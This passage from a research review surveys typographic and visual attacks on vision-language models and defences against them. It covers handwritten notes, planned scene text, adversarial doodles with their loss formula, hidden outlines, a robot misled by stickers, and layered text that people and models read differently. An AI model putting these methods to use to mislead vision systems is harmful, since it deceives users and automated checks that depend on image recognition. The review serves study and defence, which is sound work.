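| Gemini Flash | 31.5% | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 26.6% | 25.9% | 11.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 13.1% | 19.9% | 4.7% |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | 19.9% | 25.7% | 1.1% |

Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing the human and model scores directly, because they collected the human scores only to check that the shapes were visible. The people had also read an introduction with solved examples. But solved examples helped only a little when the researchers gave them to five models that can learn from examples, so the lack of practice probably explains only a small part of the gap.

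The models mostly answered with the scene, although the question asked for the shape. Shown a cat made of waves, a model would tend to say "ocean". The icon scores support this. Random guessing among the six icon categories would be right about 17% of the time, so InstructBLIP's 1.1% means it was hardly choosing among them.

CLIP also did very badly zero-shot, except in museum scenes, where the generator sometimes turned the shape into a sculpture. Hemmat and colleagues then trained CLIP on images of the everyday objects in five kinds of scene and tested it on six other kinds, with new outlines.

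| What they trained | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|
| The words of the prompt | 13.6% |
| A linear classifier on the encoder's output | 22.4% |
| The whole model | 73.0% |

The second row suggests that CLIP's image vectors contain little usable information about these shapes, so better wording alone could not solve the problem. But a model with the same design can learn to recognise them, even in new scenes. CLIP's training data probably included few such pictures, which would fit the evidence that its skill with sketches depends largely on training on drawings.

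Other kinds of training can also reduce the reliance on scenery. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes models whose training imitates the development of human vision. These models answered with the scene for 20% of the IllusionBench images, while other models did so for about 60%. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in artistic styles, which makes texture an unreliable cue, still grouped the images mainly by scene.

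Leading models also had trouble with abstract shapes in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). They did much better on the shapes of recognisable objects, but remained well below people overall. They seem to use learned information about objects to make up for poor shape recognition.

### Does shrinking the picture help?

A person who cannot see a hidden shape can step back or squint, which blurs the detail and leaves the broad pattern. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tried the equivalent for models in *SemVink*. Their test, HC-Bench, has 112 generated scenes. Half hide a word and half hide an object.

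Li and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the original pictures, no model found more than 5.4% of the hidden objects or 1.8% of the hidden words. When the question named the hidden word or object and asked whether it was there, no model scored above 10.7%. When the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models scored between 91% and 100%.

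Later tests found much smaller gains. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, ran newer models on HC-Bench in October 2026:

| Model | Original picture | One-eighth of the width and height | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4% | 33.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.8% | 28.6% | 25.0% |

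The newer models were no better than those of 2025 at finding hidden content in the original pictures, and shrinking the pictures helped them far less. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues' procedure follows a failed question with one that names the answer, so some of their high scores may include answers given after this hint. All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/56, so Peng and colleagues probably tested only the 56 pictures with hidden words and none with hidden objects.

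The researchers also collected 1,076 pictures with hidden text, mostly profile photos, from a system that checks images posted online. They scored each transcription from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the text. Six people averaged 98.6, while Qwen3-VL-235B scored 24.4, Claude Opus 5 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers were looking for real cases in which models fail.

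### Why the detail gets in the way

A smaller picture has less fine detail, but the model also divides it into fewer vectors. To separate these effects, Peng and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3.5-9B, limiting every picture to 64 vectors and comparing versions with and without strong blurring. Blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0, so fine detail must be a large part of the problem. Changing only the contrast helped much less.

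They also trained simple classifiers on the output of the model's image encoder. The classifiers detected hidden text almost perfectly but were much worse at identifying the characters. They did better when given only the vectors from the area with the text. The model may therefore receive some of the information it needs, mixed with a lot of irrelevant detail from the rest of the picture.

Training helped here, as it had with CLIP. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to match the answers of a copy that was also given a shrunken version of the picture and the correct text. Its score on the original profile photos rose from 26.5 to 88.6, and its accuracy on HC-Bench rose from 1.8% to 44.6%.

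The best recent evidence on hidden outlines comes from *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses 6,000 generated pictures. Half of them hide the outline of an object, and the other half hide a four-letter string. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, named the hidden content without being given a list of options.

| What the model receives | Outlines | Words and other strings |
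|---|---|---|
| The original picture | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| The picture shrunk to 40 pixels | 19.4% | 53.6% |
| The hidden pattern, as recovered by a separate program | 60.2% | 61.6% |

Shrinking the images helped much more with words than with outlines. The separate program, a small network trained to undo what the image generator had done, helped with both. Once the network had removed the scenery, the same model could name most of the objects, so the model's main difficulty was finding the outline.

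The result also depends on how strongly the generator imposes the hidden pattern. With shrunken pictures, the model named 37.4% of the outlines at the strongest setting and 2.8% at the weakest. People may also be unable to see some of the weakest outlines. Li and colleagues used the same kind of generator and found that people could not see the hidden content at settings below 1.2, and the weakest setting in *ControlTrace* is 1.0.

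For words, the model probably used spelling patterns to fill in letters that were unclear. When the researchers rearranged the letters of real words into meaningless strings, accuracy on the shrunken pictures fell by 34.8 points. Rearranging the letters also changes the word's overall shape, so the loss of familiar spelling may not explain the whole drop.

### Strokes that mislead CLIP

In all these tests, models miss a shape that people can see. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, tried the reverse, adding a few black lines to a photograph so that CLIP sees a different object. Their program draws six smooth curves, each defined by four points, and repeatedly moves the points to lower

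loss = average over t of [ −log p(target | photograph with strokes moved by t) ] + α · (share of pixels covered)

The first term is small when CLIP gives a high probability to the attacker's chosen wrong class. At each step, the program applies a small random tilt or stretch, t, to the strokes, because a person copying them will not place every line exactly. The second term keeps the drawing small, and α sets that term's weight. The program needs access to CLIP's internal calculations and runs for 10,000 steps, which takes about 12 minutes.

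Nara and Matsui first left out the random changes and the limit on size to see whether strokes could mislead the models at all. On ImageNet photographs that the models had classified correctly, the strokes caused a wrong answer in 199 of 200 cases for CLIP and all 200 for a ResNet-50. Strokes meant to cause a particular wrong answer succeeded less often, in 76 of 100 cases for CLIP and 66 of 100 for the ResNet-50.

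They then used the full method on an easier task with ten animals and one photograph of each. They tried to make CLIP mistake each animal for each of the other nine, which gave 90 cases, and the computer's strokes succeeded in 78. Four students used a tablet to copy these 78 drawings onto the photographs, without knowing which animal CLIP was supposed to see. The copies misled CLIP in 44 cases, which is 56% of the 78 drawings and 49% of the original 90. The 49% figure is a better estimate of how often the whole procedure works.

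The random changes made a large difference to the copies, as a separate test without the limit on size shows:

| | Cases | Computer's strokes worked | Hand copies worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without random changes | 90 | 81 | 23 |
| With random changes | 90 | 76 | 50 |

The changes also made the strokes easier to interpret. Many looked like parts of the target animal, such as spider legs added to a cat. To make CLIP classify a photograph of a bird as a butterfly, the program drew two lines on the bird's head and a triangle with two lines inside it on the body. The researchers drew the same pattern by hand on three other birds, and CLIP classified all three as butterflies.

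CLIP's butterfly label seems to depend on the bird's own outline as well as the added strokes. The same strokes did not change the answer when drawn at a different angle or on other animals, and neither did an ordinary butterfly sketch on the bird. With only ten photographs, it is hard to know how common such combinations are.

Other strokes looked like writing. In one case, when Nara and Matsui made the program cover less of the photograph, its strokes resembled the word "dog". The program searched only for small marks that would change CLIP's answer, and its formula included nothing about letters. It still produced the same kind of attack that Goh and colleagues had carried out with pen and paper.

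## 2024 to 2026: misleading text in models that answer questions

Many generative vision-language models use an image encoder from CLIP or a similar model, so the labels that mislead CLIP might mislead them too.

### Why the weakness might carry over

LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image encoder. If a note reading "taxi" changes the encoder's vectors for a photograph of a clock, the language model has no other visual information about the clock.

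The model might still give the right answer. It receives separate vectors for different parts of the picture, so it may be able to tell the lettering from the dial. It also receives the question, and can treat "What is written here?" differently from "What object is this?"

But the language model could also make the problem worse. Developers train generative models to answer questions about signs and documents, where the printed words are often the right answer. A language model can process a whole sentence, so an attacker can add a false explanation to the false name. And a language model may rely on only one of two conflicting cues, as Gavrikov and colleagues found with shape and texture. It might do the same with an object and a misleading word.

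### Lettering and the wording of the question

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed wrong answers on 1,570 images and asked two generative models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, multiple-choice questions about the images. The first task was to name the object in an ImageNet photograph with a random wrong class printed on it. In the other tasks, the printed text gave a wrong colour, a wrong number or a wrong answer to a question that needed general knowledge.

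| Task | LLaVA-1.5, no text | LLaVA-1.5, misleading text | InstructBLIP, no text | InstructBLIP, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 97.8% | 35.6% | 97.8% | 66.4% |
| Naming a colour | 89.5% | 59.5% | 86.8% | 59.5% |
| Counting | 74.4% | 40.0% | 84.2% | 58.4% |
| General knowledge | 88.3% | 45.7% | 83.3% | 59.4% |

LLaVA lost 62 points on objects, the task it had found easiest without the text. InstructBLIP lost about half as much.

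Before settling on large white letters, Cheng and colleagues varied the size, opacity, colour and position of the text. Larger and more opaque letters lowered accuracy more, but even a font size of 6 pixels lowered accuracy at naming objects by 11 points, and nearly transparent letters lowered it by almost 17 points. The text misled the models in every colour and position they tried. An attacker could therefore put a word where people are unlikely to notice it, in a colour close to the background.

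The wording of the question made a large difference to how many points LLaVA-1.5 lost to the misleading text. The table shows the average drop over the four tasks.

| What the prompt asks for | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only the letter of the answer | 42.3 |
| Attention to colours, shapes and composition, then the letter | 31.6 |
| A description of the image to help answer the question | 24.1 |
| A detailed visual description | 21.2 |
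| Attention to colours, shapes and composition, and a detailed description | 19.7 |
| The same, followed by a second look for missed details | 18.2 |

With the last prompt, accuracy on the unaltered images also rose, from 87.3% to 92.3%. A description probably helps because the model then answers partly from its own words. Once LLaVA has written that a furry animal with whiskers is lying on a sofa, it is less likely to answer with the printed word "teapot". Telling the model to ignore the lettering as well reduced the loss further, and the smallest loss in the paper is 13.9 points.

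Cheng and colleagues argue that CLIP's encoder is not at fault either, because more informative class sentences also helped CLIP. On 500 labelled photographs, such sentences improved the results of two CLIP models by 30% and 58%. But the sentences included the attack word, as in "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", and a user rarely knows that word in advance. Lemesle and colleagues' sentences had the same limitation.

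The paper's explanation is that text in the prompt redirects the encoder's attention, based on heat maps of which parts of a picture contribute most to its match with a given sentence. However, the image encoders in CLIP and LLaVA never receive the sentence or question, so its wording can only change how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output. The results therefore fit the view that the encoder passes on information about both the object and the word, and that the rest of the model often uses the wrong part.

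### Choosing a better attack word

A random wrong word is seldom the most effective, so in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Text*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) had models choose the words. In one attack, the model names a class that resembles the true one, such as "husky" for a photograph of a wolf, and the researchers write that name on the image. In the other, a more capable model such as GPT-4V proposes a wrong class and a description to make it more convincing. Attacks written by GPT-4V or LLaVA also worked on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, so an attacker does not need access to the target model.

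An early version of the paper gives the largest loss of accuracy as 33%, and later versions give 60%. The workshop version specifies that the 60% is a share of baseline performance, so the two figures could agree if the 33% means percentage points. For example, a model that falls from 55% to 22% loses 33 points, which is 60% of its original accuracy. The experiments may also have changed between versions. Either way, the 60% is not comparable with the 62 percentage points that LLaVA lost in Cheng and colleagues' test.

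How well a word already fits a picture is different from how close it is in meaning to the original answer. This difference may explain why similar classes succeed as attack text, even though Lemesle and colleagues found that words close in meaning to CLIP's original answer were no more likely to change it. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* measures the fit directly, using CLIP's similarity score for the attack text and the image. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.28 for "wolf", 0.26 for "husky" and 0.15 for "teapot" (invented numbers). An attack with "husky" then has to close a gap of only 0.02, compared with 0.13 for "teapot".

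That paper considers an attacker who puts a different text on each image, because a person or program checking many images would notice a repeated one. When the researchers attacked CLIP on ImageNet, pairing texts with images by similarity raised the success rate by 21% over random pairing. Similarities calculated with CLIP also helped against InstructBLIP. Allowing texts to repeat raised success rates further but would make the attack easier to discover. The researchers had only 579 texts to choose from, and a larger set might contain better matches.

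### SCAM: 1,162 photographs with handwritten notes

The largest test with real handwriting is SCAM, which Westerhoff and colleagues published in a journal in March 2026. Nine people used their own phones to photograph objects in homes, shops and streets, each with an unrelated English word on a sticky note beside it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 object names and 206 attack words, including road terms such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". The largest earlier collection of this kind, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs but only 100 objects and 100 words.

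Each photograph has one version with the writing covered and another in which the researchers typed the same word onto the covered note, in a standard font and the original ink colour. The models had to choose between the object and the attack word. Generative models received the two options in random order, so a habit of answering "(a)" could not favour either one.

The handwriting lowered the accuracy of the 99 contrastive models by an average of 26 percentage points, and the typed words lowered it by 36. The next table includes two of these models and all 12 generative models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

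| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-Llama3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
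| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

With two options, guessing would be right about half the time. OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 scored only 33.9%, so the note pulled the model towards the attack word rather than just confusing it. Gemma 3 12B scored 52.0%, but it was almost always right with the writing covered, so it probably followed the word on about half of the photographs rather than guessing.

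GPT-4o made few mistakes on SCAM, but it scored 0% on Clusmann and colleagues' microscope slides when they had misleading labels. A likely reason is that the slides were hard to interpret without labels, whereas a clock is easy to recognise. Lemesle and colleagues had found that written words changed CLIP's answer more often when its confidence was low. SCAM therefore provides little evidence about objects that a model would struggle to identify without the note.

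Most researchers add text by software, and Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwriting. For the contrastive models that scored above 90% with the writing covered, typed and handwritten words gave the same outcome on about 85% of the photographs. On average, only the typed word misled the model in 154 photographs, and only the handwritten word did in 18. A test with typed words will therefore usually overstate how much handwriting affects contrastive models. For generative models, the two were about equally effective.

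### Training data and the ability to read

Some of the 99 contrastive models lost almost no accuracy. The clearest pattern is that the notes had little effect on models with little training. The table gives results for models trained on unfiltered image-text pairs from CommonPool, the web data behind DataComp.

| Model | Examples processed in training | Writing covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
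| ViT-B-32 | 13 million | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| ViT-B-32 | 128 million | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| ViT-B-16 | 1 billion | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L-14 | 13 billion | 99.5% | 74.7% |

These models differ in design as well as training, but another pair are both ViT-B-32s. The one trained on 128 million examples from DataComp's selected data scored 89.8% with the writing covered and 90.6% with it visible. The one trained on 13 billion examples scored 98.9% with the writing covered and 79.3% with it visible. More training made the model better at recognising the objects but also more likely to be misled by the notes.

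The less trained models probably resisted the notes because they could not read. Park and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on DataComp began to read only after about 200 million image-text pairs, and the models that resisted had processed fewer than that. Their resistance is not much use, since they also recognise fewer objects. These models make up 13 of the 99, and without them the average drop would be about 30 points instead of 26.

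How developers select the training data also matters. Westerhoff and colleagues include seven ViT-B-16 models that processed about a billion examples each, from differently selected parts of the same pool. All seven scored between 97.6% and 98.6% with the writing covered.

| How the developers selected pairs | Accuracy with a handwritten word |
|---|---|
| Captions that overlap with ImageNet classes | 91.8% |
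| Images that resemble ImageNet's | 91.0% |
| Basic rules | 90.1% |
| No selection | 88.7% |
| DataComp's method | 80.1% |
| LAION's method | 79.2% |
| High match scores from OpenAI's CLIP | 71.2% |

The three lowest results all come from methods that use CLIP's match scores. This is consistent with the evidence that such scores favour parrot captions, which repeat the text shown in an image and so train a model to read it.

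OpenAI's models fit this explanation less well. Their ViT-B-16 scored only 39.7% with the notes, although OpenAI had not used an earlier CLIP to select its training data. The same design trained on LAION-400M, a dataset of about the same size, scored 68.9%. Something else in OpenAI's data or training must have made these models so susceptible.

### Patches, note size and design

A transformer cuts each picture into square patches before processing it. The last number in a name such as ViT-B-32 is the patch width in pixels. In a picture 224 pixels wide, ViT-B-32 has 49 patches and ViT-B-16 has 196, so small lettering is more likely to get its own patches in ViT-B-16. Westerhoff and colleagues report that models with smaller patches were generally more susceptible to misleading text.

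Their full results allow a cleaner test because they include models of both designs for six training sets. With five of these sets, ViT-B-16 was 5 to 21 points less accurate than ViT-B-32 on the photographs with notes. With LAION-400M, it was about 5 points more accurate. Smaller patches therefore seem to increase the risk, though not always.

Finer detail is evidently not the whole explanation, because higher resolution makes the letters clearer but doesn't always make them more misleading to a model. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% in the version that takes larger pictures, but SigLIP's ViT-B-16 rose from 81.4% to 85.7% between its standard version and the one for pictures 512 pixels wide.

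The size of the note had a more consistent effect, with accuracy falling as notes took up more of the picture. The number of parameters in a contrastive model made no clear difference.

The paper also reports that SigLIP models resist misleading text better than CLIP models trained on the same data, averaging 75.8% against 69.0%. However, each average covers only two models, and nearly all of the advantage comes from the larger pair. The smaller SigLIP and CLIP models differed by one point.

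### Does a larger language model help?

For generative models, Westerhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. Models inherit the weakness from their image encoders, and larger language models compensate for it.

The LLaVA results support part of this. All four models use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, which scored 33.9% by itself. All four scored higher than that, and the 34B model kept most of its accuracy. Since they share an encoder, the large differences between them must come from the language model or its training.

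The largest model in each of the LLaVA and Gemma families did best, but size alone does not protect a model. LLaVA 1.6 13B did no better than the 7B version, and the 34B model uses a language model from a different family, Yi, so its size may not be what protected it. Gemma 3 is a clearer counterexample, because the 12B model scored 6 points below the 4B model. The 12B model also scored lower on two older collections of handwritten labels, with 50.5% against 60.7% on RTA-100 and 44.6% against 50.0% on PAINT, which has 110 photographs. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, did worse than LLaVA's 34B model.

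The other explanation, that the whole system simply inherits the encoder's weakness, also seems weak. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B with a different encoder, a CLIP-type model that had scored 74.8% on the notes by itself. If the explanation were correct, the new version should have resisted the notes much better.

| | Original encoder | More resistant encoder |
|---|---|---|
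| Encoder alone, handwritten word | 33.9% | 74.8% |
| LLaVA, writing covered | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA, handwritten word | 54.7% | 45.5% |

The new version was worse at recognising objects, and the note lowered its score by 44 points, compared with 42 for the original. The researchers tried only one small language model and did not tune the training for the new encoder, so a better version might have benefited from it. But the result shows that an encoder's zero-shot classification score does not predict how LLaVA will behave with it.

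Westerhoff and colleagues also added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but this made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues had much more success with prompts that asked for a description. The warning gave the model no new information about the object, and the model still had to answer immediately with a letter.

In the LLaVA family, the 34B model was also the best at reading, scoring 69.3% on a test of questions about text in images, compared with 63.8% to 66.9% for the smaller models. Reading made the contrastive models more vulnerable, but a capable language model may be able to read a word and still recognise that it is only written on a note. The evidence is mixed, since Westerhoff and colleagues cite another study in which the generative models that read better were more susceptible. A later benchmark, RIO-Bench, tests both abilities together.

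### Text that looks as if it belongs

An attacker who knows the picture and the question can choose text that fits the scene, which is subtler than a sticky note with an unrelated word. *SceneTAP* (2024) uses a language model to plan what to write and where, so that the text misleads the vision-language model but looks natural to people.

| | Three open models, average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26.0% | 15.8% |
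| Text in the centre | 39.6% | 23.4% |
| Text in the margin | 38.1% | 19.1% |
| Planned text | 56.6% | 33.8% |

The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they include mistakes the models make without any attack (first row). Subtracting those mistakes leaves an increase of about 31 points for the open models (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2) and 18 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o lost less than 3 points in SCAM. The two studies used different questions, so comparing their figures doesn't show exactly how much the planning adds. Within *SceneTAP*, though, planned text raised GPT-4o's errors by more than twice as much as text placed in the centre. A model that is barely affected by a fixed set of notes may still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts the text to each picture.

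An attack also does not have to spell out the wrong answer. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), which Qraitem also led, looks for anything in a picture that web data has associated with a class. This includes text that shares some letters with the class name, sounds like it or looks like it, as well as graphical symbols. If a model f gives the right class ĉ for image x, the search is for an artefact a that changes the answer to the attacker's class c*:

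f(x) = ĉ, but f(x with a added) = c*

Goh and colleagues had already found in 2021 that one such symbol, the dollar sign, made CLIP label photographs as piggy banks. These attacks are harder to detect because a filter that searches images for the names of wrong classes would miss both misspellings and logos.

### A robot that picks up the sticker

In most of these tests the only consequence is a wrong answer, but a robot can act on its mistake. Iranmanesh and Liu's stickers made a simulated household robot fail in 40 attempts. In 37 of them it picked up the sticker, and in the other three it picked up an object in front of the sticker.

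The robot detects objects, crops the image around each one, and uses CLIP to compare each crop with the target object's name. It accepts a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.28. In scenes without stickers, the target object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the target object's name scores in the same range as the object, so raising the threshold enough to exclude the sticker would also exclude the object.

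The error also lasts, because the robot keeps a map of the home and marks what it has found there. In several attempts it saw the sticker, kept exploring, and later returned to collect it without checking again.

Iranmanesh and Liu had to alter the robot to make this possible. The original robot uses a detector called DETIC, which they say misleading text does not affect, so they added CLIP to represent robots that depend on it. They also confirmed that stickers can mislead EmbCLIP, an existing system that uses CLIP but can only navigate. In the main test, they placed each sticker closer to the robot's starting point than the real object, so the robot tended to see the sticker first. The result therefore does not show which it would choose if it saw both at once. Signs that give instructions to drones or vehicles are a separate problem, since a model can follow a sign without misidentifying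 any object.

### Two words in the same place

The newest model in the SCAM results is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024. Their developers have since released several newer generations, so these scores are not a good estimate of how often a note would mislead a leading model in December 2026.

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested newer models on a related problem. They made 300 images in which two texts of the same length occupy the same space, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

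They told the models that there were two texts, explained how to separate them, and asked for both. Ten people read the same images with simpler instructions. The table shows how often each text was transcribed perfectly when the images were 512 pixels wide and after they were shrunk to 64.

| | Outlined text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
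| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7% | 1.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3% | 0.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Shrinking the pictures removed the outlines, and the models could then read the shaded letters about as well as people. Evidently, the sharp lines had kept the models from recognising them. Fine detail also interfered in the earlier results for words hidden in scenery.

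When prompted for two texts, the Gemini models usually gave two, but the second was almost never right. Sometimes a model found a few of the shaded letters and guessed the rest. More often the second text was unrelated to the shading.

İncidelen and colleagues' results show that a person and a model can read different words in the same label. Someone checking pictures for misleading text might therefore see a harmless message in the shading while the model reads another in the outlines. The study tested only reading, with one style of lettering, so it does not show whether a misleading word would change which object these models name.

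## 2022 to 2026: making models ignore misleading text

Removing images with text from the training data makes CLIP much harder to mislead, but it requires training a new model, so researchers have also looked for ways to protect models that are already trained. The first methods adjusted CLIP's embeddings, weights or class sentences. Later methods switched off the parts of the image encoder that carry information about text, and the most recent ones try to use the text when the question requires it.

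### Projecting out the written words

A model can ignore lettering only if it represents lettering and objects differently. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested how closely CLIP connects written words with the things they name by classifying photographs without its text encoder. They made an image of each ImageNet class name as written text, passed these images through the image encoder, and assigned each photograph to the class whose text image had the most similar embedding.

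This method classified 10.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 63.4% for ordinary class sentences. Guessing would get 0.1%, so CLIP connects a picture of the word "playground" with a photograph of a playground, but only weakly. When shown a picture of a random string of letters, CLIP picked the matching text from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. These strings have no meaning, so CLIP's ability to read must be partly separate from its knowledge of objects.

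Materzyńska and colleagues then trained a matrix W that reduces CLIP's embedding from 512 numbers to 256, keeping the objects and dropping the lettering. They used ImageNet photographs and copies of them with a random word or nonsense string written on top. In outline, training lowers

loss = (mismatch of pairs that share an object) − (mismatch of pairs that share a word) + γ · ‖I − WWᵀ‖

The first term pulls together the embeddings of a photograph and its labelled copy, because both show the same object. The minus sign pushes apart the embeddings of the labelled copy and the label's text, which share only a word. The last term, with weight γ, keeps the directions in W at right angles to limit how much the projection distorts the embedding. Without this term, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 12.9%.

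| | Original embedding | Projected embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 56.7% | 50.4% |
| The same with a word written on them | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| Matching the labelled photograph to the text of the word | 62.6% | 0.2% |

The projection removed almost all the information that CLIP uses to read. It also reduced the drop in accuracy caused by written words from 24 points to 10, but nearly half of this improvement comes from lower accuracy on the unlabelled photographs, so the projection evidently removed some information about objects too.

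### Averaging two models

In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), the researchers trained the model further on images with misleading text. Such fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, so their method, PAINT, averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

new weight = (1 − α) · original weight + α · fine-tuned weight

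If a weight is 0.20 in the original and 0.40 after fine-tuning, α = 0.35 gives 0.27. A larger α gives more protection but moves the model further from the original.

PAINT raised the accuracy of one large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, by 41 points on real photographs with misleading labels. The training images had text added by software and included none of the classes in the real photographs, so what the model learned was not limited to particular words. Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models were easier to mislead and also easier to repair.

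### Adding one word to the class sentences

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, leave the model unchanged and put an invented word, written [DP], before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". CLIP's text encoder first turns each word into a vector, and they train only the vector for [DP]. They want "a photo of a [DP] mouse" to match a picture of a mouse but not a picture of a dog with a tag reading "mouse".

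The loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(correct class | labelled photograph, with [DP]) + 3 · D

The first part is small if the model recognises the object despite a wrong name on the photograph. D measures how much the prefix changes the model's probabilities for the same photograph without the wrong name. Removing D lowered average accuracy on ordinary photographs from 60.9% to 55.4%.

The prefix does not change the image embedding, so the embedding must already contain enough information to identify many of the labelled objects. Lemesle and colleagues had shown this with sentences that named the written word, but the prefix works even if the user does not know the word.

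To test their method, Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100, the largest collection of photographs with misleading handwritten labels before SCAM. The table gives the average accuracy of a ViT-B/32 on ten ordinary datasets, on copies of them with typed words, and on three sets of photographs with real labels: RTA-100 and two much smaller sets, one made by Materzyńska and colleagues and the other by the PAINT researchers.

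| | Ordinary images | Typed words | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

On real labels, Defense-Prefix is less than a point better than the projection, but the projection lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 12 points. PAINT does best on typed words, which resemble its training images. Its 8-point gain on real labels is far below the 41-point gain in its paper, perhaps because the model tested here is smaller.

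The average also gives the two small datasets as much weight as RTA-100. On RTA-100 alone, Defense-Prefix scores 58.0%, the projection 57.6%, PAINT 53.6% and unprotected CLIP 47.2%.

The prefix is just a word, so it can also protect other systems that compare images with class names. Azuma and Matsui tried it without further training on RegionCLIP, which finds objects in a picture. When RegionCLIP was given the correct box around each object, misleading text lowered its detection score from 65.5 to 25.0, and the prefix raised it to 41.0. When RegionCLIP had to find the boxes itself, the prefix raised the score only from 11.0 to 14.4.

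*Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a later defence, which adapts training methods that teach language models to prefer one answer to another. Like PAINT, this defence changes the model. Defense-Prefix leaves the model unchanged, but it can't protect a model such as LLaVA, which takes vectors from CLIP's image encoder and doesn't use class sentences.

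### Finding the attention heads that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, searched the image encoder for the parts that pass on written words. The encoder is a transformer, which has a vector for each patch of the picture and one extra vector, the class token, that collects information from the patches and becomes the image embedding. Attention heads move this information into the class token. In each layer, every head gives each patch and the class token itself a weight, which sets how much the head copies from it. Each head's weights add up to 1.

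The researchers first trained two simple classifiers at every layer, one to identify the object from the class token and the other to identify a word written on the image. Object accuracy rose gradually through the network. Word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half and passed 99% at the end.

To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated a score for each head:

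score = Σ over images of (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the patches with text, 0.2 to the other patches and 0.2 to the class token. That image adds 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 to the head's score. Only a few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network. The classifiers could identify the words well only after these heads.

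One of these heads also attended more strongly to the patches in some ordinary ImageNet pictures. The researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in these pictures, so the head responds to existing text as well as text they had added.

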